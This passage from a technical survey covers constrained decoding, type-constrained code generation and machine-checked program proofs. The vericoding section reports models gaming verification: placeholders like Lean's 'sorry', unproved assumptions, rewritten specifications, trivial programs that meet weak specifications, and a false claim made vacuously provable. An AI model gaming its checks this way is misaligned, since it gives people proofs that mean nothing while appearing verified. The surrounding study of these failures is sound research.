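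Refusals are another exception. If a service lets the model decline a harmful request in plain words, the refusal does not fit the schema, and the receiving program has to handle it separately. If the service applies the mask anyway, the model can refuse only within the schema's fields. Missing facts cause a similar problem. If a schema requires a due date for every invoice, the model has to supply one even when the invoice has none, unless the schema also accepts an empty value.

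The first condition, that the constrainer is correct, is often not met. A constrainer is sound if it lets only valid outputs through and complete if it blocks no valid output. JSON Schema has dozens of features, and few engines support all of them. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from real software and tested six engines, including the structured-output modes of OpenAI and Google's Gemini. The table gives their January 2025 results for the easiest group they tested and one of the hardest, as percentages of all schemas in each group.

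| | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid output | Hard GitHub schemas: accepted | Hard GitHub schemas: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100 | 90 | 100 | 13 |
| Guidance | 98 | 96 | 60 | 41 |
| llama.cpp | 98 | 95 | 61 | 39 |
| Outlines | 99 | 95 | 47 | 3 |
| XGrammar | 100 | 93 | 69 | 28 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 89 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini | 86 | 86 | under 1 | not reported |

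The open-source engines ran with a model of only 1 billion weights, while OpenAI and Google used their own models, so the rows are not fully comparable. Most of Outlines' failures were timeouts. OpenAI and Google accepted few of the hard schemas, but OpenAI's output was valid for all those it accepted. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) notes that vendors still differ in how strictly they enforce a schema.

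When a schema uses a feature that an engine doesn't support, the engine can reject the schema or ignore the feature. Geng and colleagues also ran the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features. Guidance failed to compile some schemas in 25 categories and let invalid objects through in one. XGrammar had compilation errors in 3 categories and let invalid objects through in 38. Ignoring a feature is worse than rejecting the schema for a user who relies on the guarantee, because nothing in the output reveals the problem.

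XGrammar still had this weakness in 2026. Cao and colleagues tested it on 305 schemas that their own compiler had rejected as too difficult. XGrammar accepted 298 of them, and for 124 of those the researchers found an invalid text that it would let through. For example, it accepts the number 0 for a schema that requires an object. This share is not a good estimate for ordinary schemas, because the researchers chose difficult ones. A developer can easily catch these errors by running a standard JSON Schema validator on the finished output.

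A validator for the division schema would accept {"q": 4, "r": 9}, because both values are whole numbers and JSON Schema cannot express the rule x = r + y × q. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such errors occur when models extract facts from documents and transcripts. It put the schema in the prompt and compared every value with a verified answer. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score of 21 models, satisfied the schema 99.3 percent of the time, but only 79.8 percent of its values matched and 46.9 percent of its responses were entirely right. The scoring was strict, so "United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American". Other errors were real, such as "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist".

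### How masking distorts the probabilities

Masking also changes how likely each valid output is. Suppose a form has a country field that accepts only "Austria" and "Belgium", and the first letter of each name is a separate token. The model assigns probability 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B as the first letter. After A, it nearly always writes "Australia" and writes "Austria" with probability 0.01. After B, it always writes "Belgium".

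One way to get valid answers without distorting the probabilities is to let the model write freely and discard every answer not on the list. The model writes "Austria" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "Belgium" with probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Austria therefore makes up 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8 percent, of the remaining answers.

With masking, Austria's share is 90 percent. Both letters can lead to a valid answer, so the constrainer blocks neither at the first step. When the model has written "Austr" and would continue with "alia", the constrainer forces it to write "ia" instead, and the model can't go back and choose B. Neither method can return Australia, the model's most probable answer, and the output doesn't show that the schema excluded it.

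Özgü and colleagues use an example with more outcomes. Their grammar accepts 00000 and all 16 five-digit strings of zeros and ones that start with 1. A model that picks each digit at random should produce each of the 17 valid strings equally often. Under masking, it produces 00000 half the time, because that is the only valid string that starts with 0.

### Correcting the distortion

Throwing away invalid answers gives exactly the right probabilities, but it takes about nine attempts per valid answer in the country example and far more when valid outputs are rare. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024), Park and colleagues looked for a way to get the same distribution with fewer wasted attempts. The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would produce a valid text. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*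 (2025) calls this chance expected future grammaticality. It is 0.01 for A and 1 for B, so the correction brings Austria back to 8 percent. In general, nobody can compute it exactly, because it is a sum over all possible continuations.

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from failures. It starts by assuming that every continuation is valid. When a sample is invalid, it subtracts that sample's probability from the path that led there. In the country example, one failed attempt at "Australia" removes 0.891 from A's 0.9, which leaves 0.009, and the next draw has the right probabilities. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp works well only when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, as they do here. In long texts the number of possible errors grows exponentially, and the algorithm has to find each one. According to *Constrained Sampling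 for Language Models Should Be Easy*, the estimates can take thousands of samples to start settling.

Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate the correction in advance. They generate 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and record which ones are valid. The small model learns to predict validity from the parser's state and the candidate token. It only reweights tokens that the constrainer already allows, so the output is still guaranteed to fit the grammar. On average, the distance from the correct distribution was between a fifth and a quarter of what masking alone produced, and generation took at most 25 percent longer. In the same tests, ASAp ran up to 20 times slower than masking and on average ended up further from the correct distribution.

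More accurate probabilities do not necessarily produce better answers, because the target is still the model's own distribution. *GrammarRL* (2026) compares several sampling methods that generate ten candidates at once. On a task called Gloss, the most elaborate method scored 0.236, while taking the highest-scoring token at each step scored 0.339. *GrammarRL* instead trains the model to work under the grammar, which raised the score to as much as 0.559 without extra candidates.

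### Do format constraints harm reasoning?

Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that requiring formats such as JSON, XML or YAML made models worse at reasoning. One plausible reason is that a format can prevent a model from working through a problem in writing before it answers. A schema with only an answer field leaves no room for reasoning, and in a schema that puts the answer first, any reasoning comes too late to affect it. In a 2024 reply on the blog of the company .txt, Will Kurt blamed the results on inadequate prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas.

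Geng and colleagues repeated three of the disputed tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, using a schema with a reasoning field followed by an answer field. The tasks were joining the last letters of names, tracking objects that people swap, and solving school maths problems. The model scored 50.7, 52.6 and 80.1 percent without constraints, and 54.0, 55.9 and 83.8 percent with Guidance. The Guidance project published the benchmark, but the other three engines didn't lower the score on any task either. The results support Kurt's view, but only for schemas that leave room to reason.

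CRANE, a decoding method that Banerjee and colleagues published in 2025, avoids the problem by letting the model reason freely and applying the grammar only between special markers. XGrammar-2 can do much the same for agents. It lets the model write ordinary text until it opens a tool call with a tag, then enforces that tool's schema.

Constraints can still reduce accuracy outside reasoning tasks. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) tested models on producing data such as orders and invoices. Constrained decoding helped some weaker models, but the first-attempt accuracy of the very large Hermes-4-405B fell from 92.5 to 35.0 percent. Averaged over all models, first-attempt accuracy fell by two to three points on three of the four kinds of data and rose by about three on the fourth.

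Cao and colleagues traced a large loss of accuracy to fixing the order of JSON fields. JSON allows any order, but an automaton that accepts every order of k required fields needs at least 2^k states to record which ones are present, or over a million for 20 fields. Earlier exact methods for diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right, therefore fixed the order. On 2,495 function-calling tasks, DiffusionGemma got 37.3 percent right with a fixed order and 81.6 percent when any order was allowed. LLaDA2.2, another diffusion model, got 72.7 and 81.6 percent. All outputs satisfied their schemas in both cases, so checking validity alone would not have revealed the difference.

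## Forcing generated TypeScript to pass the type checker

The grammars used to constrain a model's output can enforce a program's syntax, but they can't express every rule a compiler checks, such as the rule that a program may use only variables it has declared. TypeScript adds types to JavaScript, and its compiler rejects programs that break the type rules. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models and found that on average 94 percent of the compilation errors in the TypeScript they generated were type errors. The other 6 percent were syntax errors, which a grammar can prevent.

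One of their examples is a function that tests whether a piece of text is a whole number. The model has stored the text's numeric value in a variable called `num` and has just written `parseInt(num`. CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which is grammatical, but `parseInt` expects a string and `num` is a number, so the program does not compile. The continuation `.toString()` first converts `num` to a string, and the program compiles. A constrainer that checks only the grammar would allow both continuations.

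### Checking an unfinished program

The constrainer has to determine whether an unfinished program can still be completed into a well-typed one. An ordinary type checker can't do this, because it is built for complete programs and would reject every unfinished one.

Mündler and colleagues built an automaton that reads the program one character at a time. It records its position in the grammar, the names declared so far, their types, and the type that the surrounding code requires next. They designed it so that every state it can reach can lead to at least one complete, well-typed program. By the same argument as for JSON, every output that the model finishes is then well typed.

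The difficult case is an expression that doesn't yet have the required type. In the example, num is a number and parseInt needs a string. The constrainer searches a graph whose points are types and whose arrows are operations that lead from one type to another. From "number", the member toString leads to "function that takes nothing and returns a string", and calling that function leads to "string". Since a path exists, the constrainer allows a dot after num. It blocks a comma, because that would end the argument while it is still a number. Each arrow stands for actual code, with constants filling in any arguments, so any path the search finds corresponds to text that completes the expression.

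However, the graph is infinite. TypeScript values have a member called valueOf, a function that returns the value itself. That function has its own valueOf, which returns the function, and so on. To make sure the search stops, Mündler and colleagues skip types that are more complex than both the starting type and the goal, unless they lead to a basic type the search hasn't seen. This makes the constrainer incomplete, meaning it can block a program the compiler would accept. They expect such programs to be rare in practice.

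The constrainer is also incomplete because TypeScript is so large. The official compiler has more than 427,000 lines of code, and the constrainer has 11,249. It does not support user-defined classes, most imports, or calls to functions defined later in the program. The soundness proof covers only a small core language. The constrainer handles more of TypeScript than that, but the evidence that it handles the rest correctly is about 400 unit tests and frequent comparisons with the official compiler.

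Checking every token in the vocabulary at each step was so slow that every test program ran past a five-minute limit. The software instead draws a token and checks it. If the constrainer rejects the token, the software removes it and draws again. With Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, the first draw passed 99.4 percent of the time. The median time per problem rose by 39 percent on one benchmark and 52 percent on the other.

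### Fewer compilation errors, slightly more correct programs

The two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, consist of short programming problems with unit tests. Mündler and colleagues used TypeScript versions with 159 and 384 problems, respectively, and sampled the models' outputs at a temperature of 1. When the models wrote new functions or translated them from Python, type constraints reduced compilation errors by 75 percent on HumanEval and 52 percent on MBPP. A perfect grammar constraint would have reduced them by 9 percent on HumanEval and 5 percent on MBPP.

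Functional correctness, the share of programs that pass the unit tests, rose much less. The average relative gain was 3.5 percent for new functions and 5 percent for translations. It was 37 percent for repairing programs that had failed to compile, a task on which the unconstrained models did poorly. Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest model, went from 79.6 to 81.8 percent on new HumanEval functions.

In one successful case, DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a loop that searches for the largest divisor of n and then tried to end the function. The loop returns nothing if n is negative, but the function is declared to return a number. The constrainer blocked the closing brace, and the model added a line that returns 1. The type rules require only that the function return a number, so returning 7 would also have passed.

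Some outputs still failed to compile, because the guarantee covers only programs that the model finishes. For example, CodeLlama 34B tried to use a member called sort on a number, which doesn't have one. The constrainer steered it to toString, and the model then kept chaining conversions until it ran out of tokens.

### What happened when every program was constrained

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues reported the opposite result in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (June 2026), with the same constrainer and the same six models. They ran all six on HumanEval, and the weakest and strongest on MBPP, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. They repeated each setting ten times, generating about 104,000 programs in total. Unconstrained models solved more problems in all 24 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. The table gives percentages for HumanEval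 at a temperature of 0.1.

| Model | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, constrained | Compiles, unconstrained | Compiles, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.7 | 32.0 | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.4 | 50.5 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 70.4 | 67.6 | 98.3 | 94.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 82.3 | 72.3 | 98.1 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8 | 68.0 | 98.3 | 95.6 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.3 | 46.5 | 92.6 | 94.9 |

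For four of the models, constrained programs even compiled less often than unconstrained ones. Each run had a limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds, and a program cut off at the limit usually doesn't compile. Qwen hit a limit in 3.5 percent of its runs with constraints and almost never without them. Some of the other failures occurred because the constrainer crashed. At high temperatures, the constraint did help weaker models write code that compiles. At a temperature of 1, it raised CodeLlama's share of compiling programs from 85.5 to 92 percent, but it didn't raise the share of correct ones.

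Biagiola and colleagues attribute the losses to incompleteness. They collected 4,231 programs that Gemma-2-2B had written without constraints and that the TypeScript compiler accepted. The constrainer rejected 982 of them, or 23 percent.

One of these programs counts the even and odd palindromes between 1 and n, where a palindrome is a number that reads the same in both directions. The unconstrained model writes a loop that calls a helper function, isPalindrome, and defines the helper below the loop, which is normal TypeScript. The constrainer doesn't support calls to functions that are defined later, so once the model has written "is", it can continue only with the name of a function that already exists.

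Under the constraint, the model completes the name as isNaN, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number". Like isPalindrome, it takes a number and returns true or false, so the program passes the type checker. But isNaN is false for every whole number, so a counter that increases only when isNaN(i) is true stays at zero. The model later defines a helper called isN, which the program never calls. In other runs, the same substitution caused the model to repeat text until it reached a limit.

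Biagiola and colleagues also measured how probable each program was under the model's own next-token distributions. At a temperature of 0.1, the constrained programs were significantly less probable than the unconstrained ones on 22 percent of the problems and more probable on 2 percent, averaged across models and benchmarks. For Gemma-2-2B, the programs that ran into a limit were the least probable. On problems it solved both with and without constraints, the two sets of programs were about equally probable. This fits the explanation that constraints do harm by forcing the model away from a program it would otherwise have written.

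### The model, the target and the constrainer

Biagiola and colleagues describe the problem in general terms by comparing three sets of programs. The model language contains the programs that the model is reasonably likely to write. The target language contains the valid programs, which here are those the TypeScript compiler accepts. The constrained language contains the programs that the constrainer allows.

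The constrained language lies inside the target language if the constrainer is sound, and contains all of the target language if the constrainer is complete. The damage comes from valid programs that the model would have written but the constrainer blocks, such as the isPalindrome solution. These programs are in both the model language and the target language but not in the constrained language.

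Biagiola and colleagues call the overlap of the three sets "alignment", which is not the word's usual meaning in AI safety. They define it as the number of programs in all three sets divided by the number in at least one. This ratio can't be computed directly because there are infinitely many valid TypeScript programs, so in their experiments they measure how many of a model's programs the constrainer accepts. They recommend prioritizing soundness, because an unsound constrainer offers no guarantee, and then reducing the damage from incompleteness. Extending the constrainer can reduce that damage, as can training the model to write programs that the constrainer accepts.

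They tried the training on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-32B. From each benchmark, they chose the problems for which the constrainer had accepted fewer than a tenth of the model's programs. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and receives a score for each. A program scored 1 if the constrainer accepted it and 0 otherwise.

Across both models, the share of unconstrained HumanEval programs that the constrainer accepted rose from 72 to 92 percent, and far fewer runs hit a limit. Under constraints, Qwen's functional correctness on HumanEval rose from 72.3 to 77.6 percent, still below the 82 percent it reached without them. The gap between Gemma's constrained and unconstrained scores nearly closed, but only because its unconstrained score fell from 35.7 to 32.8 percent. Training rewarded any program the constrainer accepted, including wrong ones. Biagiola and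 colleagues trained and tested on problems from the same benchmarks, so the effect on new problems could be smaller.

### A constrainer that blocks nothing valid

To isolate the effect of incompleteness, Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a simple configuration file format with lines such as `port = 8080`. They wrote a constrainer for the full grammar. It blocks no valid document, but it is slightly unsound because it can't prevent a document from defining the same key twice. They then made incomplete versions by banning one feature at a time. They tested the constrainers on 100 tasks, each with a written specification. The table gives the percentage of outputs that exactly matched the reference document.

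| Constraint | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Full grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No space before "=" | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |
| No optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No dotted keys (a.b = 1) | 48.8 | 41.3 | 63.0 |

The full grammar improved Gemma's score by 54 percent and Qwen-2.5's by 2.5 percent. It made no difference to the 80-billion-weight model, which almost never makes syntax errors.

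With the space before the equals sign banned, that largest model gave 97 percent fewer correct answers than with the full grammar. TOML can express the same content without these spaces, so the loss reflects only how the model usually writes. Most of these runs failed because they exceeded a 60-second limit, and some might have succeeded with a longer one. The bans on comments and dotted keys did no harm. The number of programs a constrainer blocks therefore matters less than whether the model tends to write them.

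### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ mainly in how they used the constrainer. Because the constrainer doesn't cover all of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues first let the model write freely and applied the constraint only when a program failed to compile. A program that doesn't compile can't pass any tests, so this can't lower the score. Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program, including those that would have been correct anyway. When 98 percent of a model's programs already compile, as Qwen's did, constraining all of them can break many programs while fixing very few.

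The two sets of results are therefore compatible. An incomplete constrainer helps when it is used only after a program fails to compile, but does harm when it is used by default. Mündler and colleagues also gave the constrained models a second attempt at failed programs, which the unconstrained models did not get. They don't report how many of these programs a second unconstrained attempt would have fixed, so part of their gain may come from trying again.

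These findings are less certain to apply to the leading models of 2026, because the six models in the TypeScript tests date from 2023 and 2024. Constraints clearly help less as models make fewer errors, but the harm they cause doesn't shrink in the same way. Qwen-2.5-32B, the strongest of the six, lost the most on HumanEval at a temperature of 0.1, and the largest model in the TOML test had the worst collapse. A stronger model may also use more of the features that an incomplete constrainer doesn't support.

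Type constraints could still help in languages with stricter rules or less training data. Mündler and colleagues cite a test in which 18 percent of o1-mini's solutions and 39 percent of DeepSeek R1's solutions to difficult Rust problems failed to compile. These models are also old by now, and a constrainer for Rust would probably be incomplete, like the one for TypeScript. HumanEval and MBPP contain only short, self-contained functions, and the TypeScript constrainer can't handle the classes and imports of a typical project, so neither study shows what happens in large programs.

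Companies that sell access to their models usually return only the chosen tokens, not the full next-token distribution, so they would have to build type constraints into their own systems, as some have done for JSON schemas. Developers can already run the real compiler on the finished code and give the model its errors, as Sumner did in the Bun port. That takes extra attempts, but it never blocks a valid program.

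### From types to equivalence

Each of these constrainers enforces one set of rules. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that lets users define their own. A user supplies a grammar and one or more "pruners", which are functions that remove programs that break a rule from a set of programs. At each step, ChopChop finds the set of all possible programs that begin with the current text, applies the pruners, and checks whether any programs remain.

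Suppose the output must be a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and the text so far is `1+2`. ChopChop blocks a second plus sign because it would finish the number 2, which is even. It allows another digit because the text could still become `1+221`, which adds two odd numbers to get 222. ChopChop stores the infinite set of possible completions as a finite definition that refers to itself, much as "a sum is a number, or a sum plus a number" covers sums of any length.

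The same method can require a program to be equivalent to a reference program. This applies translation validation during generation, whereas earlier sections applied it to finished programs. Nagy and colleagues asked models to rewrite short formulas, for example by naming a repeated part. They tested three models with 7 to 13 billion weights at five temperatures on ten tasks, for a total of 150 runs per method. When the prompt asked the models to mark where their code begins and ends, they produced an equivalent program in 26 runs without constraints and in 124 with ChopChop.

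A grammar alone scored 39. In one case, a model wrote "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program", and the grammar accepted it as a series of function calls. ChopChop blocks such text because the words are not variables in the original formula. The test measures equivalence, not the quality of the rewriting, so copying the original formula unchanged would also count as a success.

### What undecidability costs

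Deciding whether an unfinished program has a valid completion can be impossible even when any finished program is easy to check. An unfinished program has infinitely many possible completions, so a search that tries them one by one never ends if none is valid. According to Nagy and colleagues, the general problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. A constrainer for such a property must misjudge some unfinished programs or sometimes fail to answer.

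ChopChop counts two programs as equivalent only if a fixed list of rewriting rules, such as replacing x + y with y + x, turns one into the other. The constrainer can decide this exactly, but it blocks programs that are equivalent for reasons outside the list. Nagy and colleagues looked through 600 outputs of the two weaker methods and found eight that a person could consider equivalent but the rules did not recognise.

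For types, ChopChop errs in the opposite direction from Mündler and colleagues' constrainer. It never rules out a well-typed program that its grammar covers, but it sometimes allows a partial program that has no valid completion. The model can then run out of time trying to finish it. ChopChop still never outputs an ill-typed program, because the finished program has to pass a full check.

A model can also reach a dead end when the constrainer works correctly. In one of Nagy and colleagues' examples, a model declared a variable as constant and later tried to change it. ChopChop would block the change, but the declaration was valid when the model wrote it. According to Nagy and colleagues, models usually fail to recover from such conflicts and instead fill the remaining space with blanks, comments or nested arithmetic.

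ChopChop's TypeScript test also supports Biagiola and colleagues' explanation. ChopChop covered a smaller part of TypeScript than Mündler and colleagues' tool, and the test was limited to 72 problems that can be solved within that part. Unconstrained models wrote programs that compiled in 781 of 1,080 runs. Enforcing ChopChop's grammar alone reduced this to 651, because it blocked valid code outside the supported part. Adding the type rules raised it to 932, and Mündler and colleagues' tool, with its wider coverage, reached 1,035. These figures measure whether the programs compiled, not whether they were correct.

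### Safety rules for C

Type checkers for most languages accept a division by zero, as in the earlier expression div(3, 0). *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, October 2026) extends constrained decoding to errors of this kind in C. The system enforces rules against dividing by zero, using a null pointer (an address that points to nothing) and reading a variable before it has a value.

In their example, a model writes a function that takes a whole number num, requests memory for one integer and stores the result of 16 / num there. The request can fail and return a null pointer, and num can be zero. If the model uses the pointer or divides without checking first, nothing it writes afterwards can repair the mistake, so the constrainer has to block it at that point. The constrainer allows the division only if the earlier code establishes the precondition that num is not zero, for instance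 with an enclosing if statement.

Enforcing this requires tracking the possible values of variables along every path through the program. Maghera and colleagues argue that ChopChop's way of storing sets of programs is badly suited to this, because it would need a separate symbol for each combination of values. AGDecode instead treats the unfinished program as a syntax tree with holes for the missing parts. It translates the tree and the safety rules into logical formulas, and an external solver determines whether the holes can be filled in a way that satisfies them. Alive2 uses the same general kind of solver to compare programs.

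Maghera and colleagues prove that this method is sound and complete, and they checked the core of the proof in Rocq. The theorem assumes an ideal solver that answers every query correctly, but real solvers sometimes return "unknown". AGDecode can then reject the token, which preserves soundness but may block a valid program, with the risks that Biagiola and colleagues measured. Or it can let the model continue and query the solver again when more of the program exists, but then the output has the guarantee only if a later result settles the question.

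## Programs that a model delivers with a machine-checked proof

Constrainers such as AGDecode must check a program while the model is still writing it, which limits them to fairly simple rules. A proof checker receives the finished program and can enforce any property that someone can state and prove, including Hoare's postcondition for division. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "vericoding" for a process in which a language model receives a formal specification and writes a program and a proof that the program meets it, and a checker then accepts or rejects the proof. The model does not need to be trusted, because a sound checker accepts only valid proofs.

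### How the model and the checker work together

Most of this work uses Dafny, Verus or Lean. Dafny is a programming language with built-in contracts, and Verus adds contracts to Rust. In both, the model writes the code and hints such as loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through a loop, like Hoare's equation x = r + y × q. The verifier turns the code, the contract and the hints into logical formulas, and an automatic solver like the one in Alive2 tries to prove them.

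Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The model writes a proof as a series of steps, Lean expands them into a complete formal proof, and Lean's kernel checks every inference. This takes more writing than giving an automatic solver a few hints. However, *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) notes that automatic solvers are black boxes when they fail, whereas Lean shows the intermediate steps, so a model can see where its proof went wrong and repair it.

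In Bursuc and colleagues' tests, the model received a file with the specification and gaps for the code and the proof. If the checker rejected the result, the software returned the error messages to the model, which usually had five attempts in total. A script also searched the model's output for ways around the checker. Lean's keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and Dafny and Verus let a programmer assume a statement without proving it. A model could also rewrite the specification so that every program satisfies it. The software therefore has to reject placeholders and unproved assumptions, and keep the model from changing the specification.

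### Why "the output is ordered" does not specify sorting

The specification can still be too weak. Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that no number in the output may be larger than the one after it. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. The proof is trivial, and a sound checker would correctly accept it.

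The obvious repairs leave gaps too. If the output must also be as long as the input, the function can return a list of zeros. If it must also contain the same values as the input, the function can no longer make up numbers, but for the input 3, 1, 3 it could return 1, 1, 3. The specification has to count how often each value occurs:

1. If position i comes before position j, the number at i is no larger than the number at j.
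2. Every number occurs in the output exactly as often as in the input.

For any list of numbers, only one output satisfies both conditions.

A model could meet this specification with insertion sort, which sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and inserts that number before the first element that is at least as large. The proof needs two facts about insertion: it keeps an ordered list ordered, and it adds exactly one occurrence of the inserted number. The method works for an empty list, and the two facts show that if it works for lists of n numbers, it also works for lists of n + 1. It therefore works for lists of every length.

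The specification still leaves out running time, as CompCert's theorem does, so the checker would accept either insertion sort or merge sort. On a million numbers in random order, insertion sort needs about 250 billion comparisons and merge sort needs about 20 million.

Ye and colleagues look for gaps in specifications by testing them with deliberately wrong outputs. One task in their benchmark, Verina, is to remove the element at a given position from an array. The precondition is that the position exists. The postcondition is that the result is one element shorter, everything before the position is unchanged, and everything after it has moved one place to the left. Removing the third element of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 should give 1, 2, 4, 5. The tests also include the wrong results 1, 2, 4 (too short), 2, 2, 4, 5 (wrong at the start) and 1, 2, 4, 4 (wrong at the end). Each breaks only one part of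 the postcondition, so a specification without that part would accept it.

### What the benchmarks measured

Verina scores models separately on writing the code, the specification and the proof. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines these tasks. The model starts from an English description, writes a specification and proves that it is equivalent to a hidden, human-written reference specification. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference specification. In Bursuc and colleagues' much larger benchmark, the model starts from a finished specification.

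*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests only the writing of proofs. Its theorems come from 23 existing Lean projects, on subjects such as compiler correctness and cryptographic protocols. The table also includes *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), which tests CLEVER.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best results in the paper named |
|---|---|---|
| Vericoding (Bursuc and colleagues) | 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus, 7,141 in Lean | 2025: at least one of nine models solved 82 percent in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean |
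| Verina (Ye and colleagues) | 189 in Lean | 2025, one attempt: 72.6 percent of programs and 52.3 percent of specifications (OpenAI's o3), 11.2 percent of proofs (Goedel Prover V2, a model specialised in proofs); up to 20.1 percent of proofs with 64 rounds of repair |
| CLEVER (Sosso and colleagues) | 161 in Lean | 2025: 1 problem solved from start to finish; 2026: 59 problems |
| VeriSoftBench (Xin and colleagues) | 500 in Lean | 2026, Gemini 3 Pro: 41.0 percent with selected context, 34.8 percent with the whole project |

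The vericoding scores in the table combine nine models. The best single model in Dafny, Claude Opus 4.1, solved 67.5 percent of the tasks. GPT-5 did best in the other two languages, solving 30.9 percent in Verus and 17.9 percent in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Lean came last because models had trained mostly on its use in mathematics, not on proofs about programs. The models wrote programs easily in all three languages but struggled to prove them correct. On Verina, o3 showed the same gap, completing only 4.9 percent of the proofs with one attempt at each.

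Models have improved so much that the 2025 Lean scores are probably far too low for current ones. Bursuc and colleagues' Lean tasks included CLEVER's 161 reference specifications, and the nine models they tested together solved 13 of them. In 2026, GPT-5.4 alone wrote and proved programs for 105, Claude Opus 4.6 for 104 and Kimi K2.5, an open model, for 77. Part of the improvement comes from running the 2026 models as agents that could search Lean's libraries and test partial proofs.

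Proofs are still harder to produce for large projects. A proof about a short function relies mostly on Lean's standard libraries, while a proof about a compiler relies on long chains of definitions that exist only in that project. Xin and colleagues found that models succeeded less often as these chains grew. In their test with selected context, models received the definitions and theorems that a known proof uses, which a developer would not have in advance. Even with this help and eight attempts, each followed by up to three repairs, Claude Opus 4.5 proved 31.2 percent of the theorems and GPT-5.2 proved 12.6 percent. Aristotle, a specialised prover from Harmonic, reached 69 percent on 100 tasks, but in an easier setting where Gemini 3 Pro reached 65 percent. All these models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

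### When the reference specification is wrong

The empty-list problem also occurs in practice. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak. Another 15 percent were poor translations from another language. The models sometimes satisfied a weak specification with a trivial program.

Sosso and colleagues found far more errors in CLEVER, although people had written its specifications with some care. Three agents attempted every problem. An agent that could not prove its own specification equivalent to the reference could report the reference as wrong. The audit classed 80 of the 161 references as arguably wrong. Thakur and colleagues reviewed and accepted all the findings.

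In 48 of the 80, the specification used Lean incorrectly. The most common mistake was writing "and" where the meaning required "if". Suppose a function should return the largest number if the list is non-empty. A specification with "and" requires that the list is non-empty and that the function returns the largest number, which no program can satisfy when the list is empty. In other cases, the specification was based on a misreading of the English description.

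Proving programs correct often did not expose these errors. Claude proved 104 programs correct against the references, but 34 of those references were flawed, as were 33 of the 105 for GPT-5.4. About a third of the machine-checked proofs were therefore valid proofs of a specification that did not match the description. This happened more often when the mistake made the specification weaker, since a correct program can still satisfy a specification that requires too little.

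Requiring a proof of equivalence to the reference doesn't solve the problem. For 13 problems, the reference was sound but the models' specifications followed another defensible reading of the English, so the proof failed. The readings differed most often on how a function should treat inputs at the edge of its domain. CLEVER's definition of equivalence also has a gap. It requires only that any program satisfying one specification also satisfies the other, so any two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent.

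Four problems were impossible for other reasons. One depends on the Collatz conjecture, which nobody has proved or disproved. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

Claude wrote its own specification and a program with a proof for 151 of the 157 remaining problems (96.2 percent), counting only specifications that the agents judged to be valid readings of the description. It solved 59 problems by CLEVER's own criterion. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgments and found them reliable, but no checker can confirm that a specification matches an English description.

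### Getting from a request to a specification

Few people who ask a model for a program could write the two sorting conditions themselves. A research system called Astrogator tries to solve this problem for Ansible, a language that administrators use to set up computers. It expresses the user's request in a query language that has an exact formal meaning but reads much like English. After the user confirms that the query matches what they want, a verifier checks the model's code against the query. The verifier works out the code's effects without running it, and takes facts about particular systems from a knowledge base so that the user doesn't have to state them.

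In a test on 21 tasks, Astrogator's verifier confirmed correct code in 83 percent of cases and identified incorrect code in 92 percent. The approach also relies on the user to notice when a query is slightly wrong. This is easier than noticing a mistake in Lean, partly because the domain is restricted. A query language for arbitrary programs would need a much larger vocabulary.

If the model writes the specification and nobody reviews it, the result can be a valid proof of something irrelevant. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) collect examples in *The proof is in the spec*, written for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification. In one test, a model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the claim became provable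 because it covered no cases.

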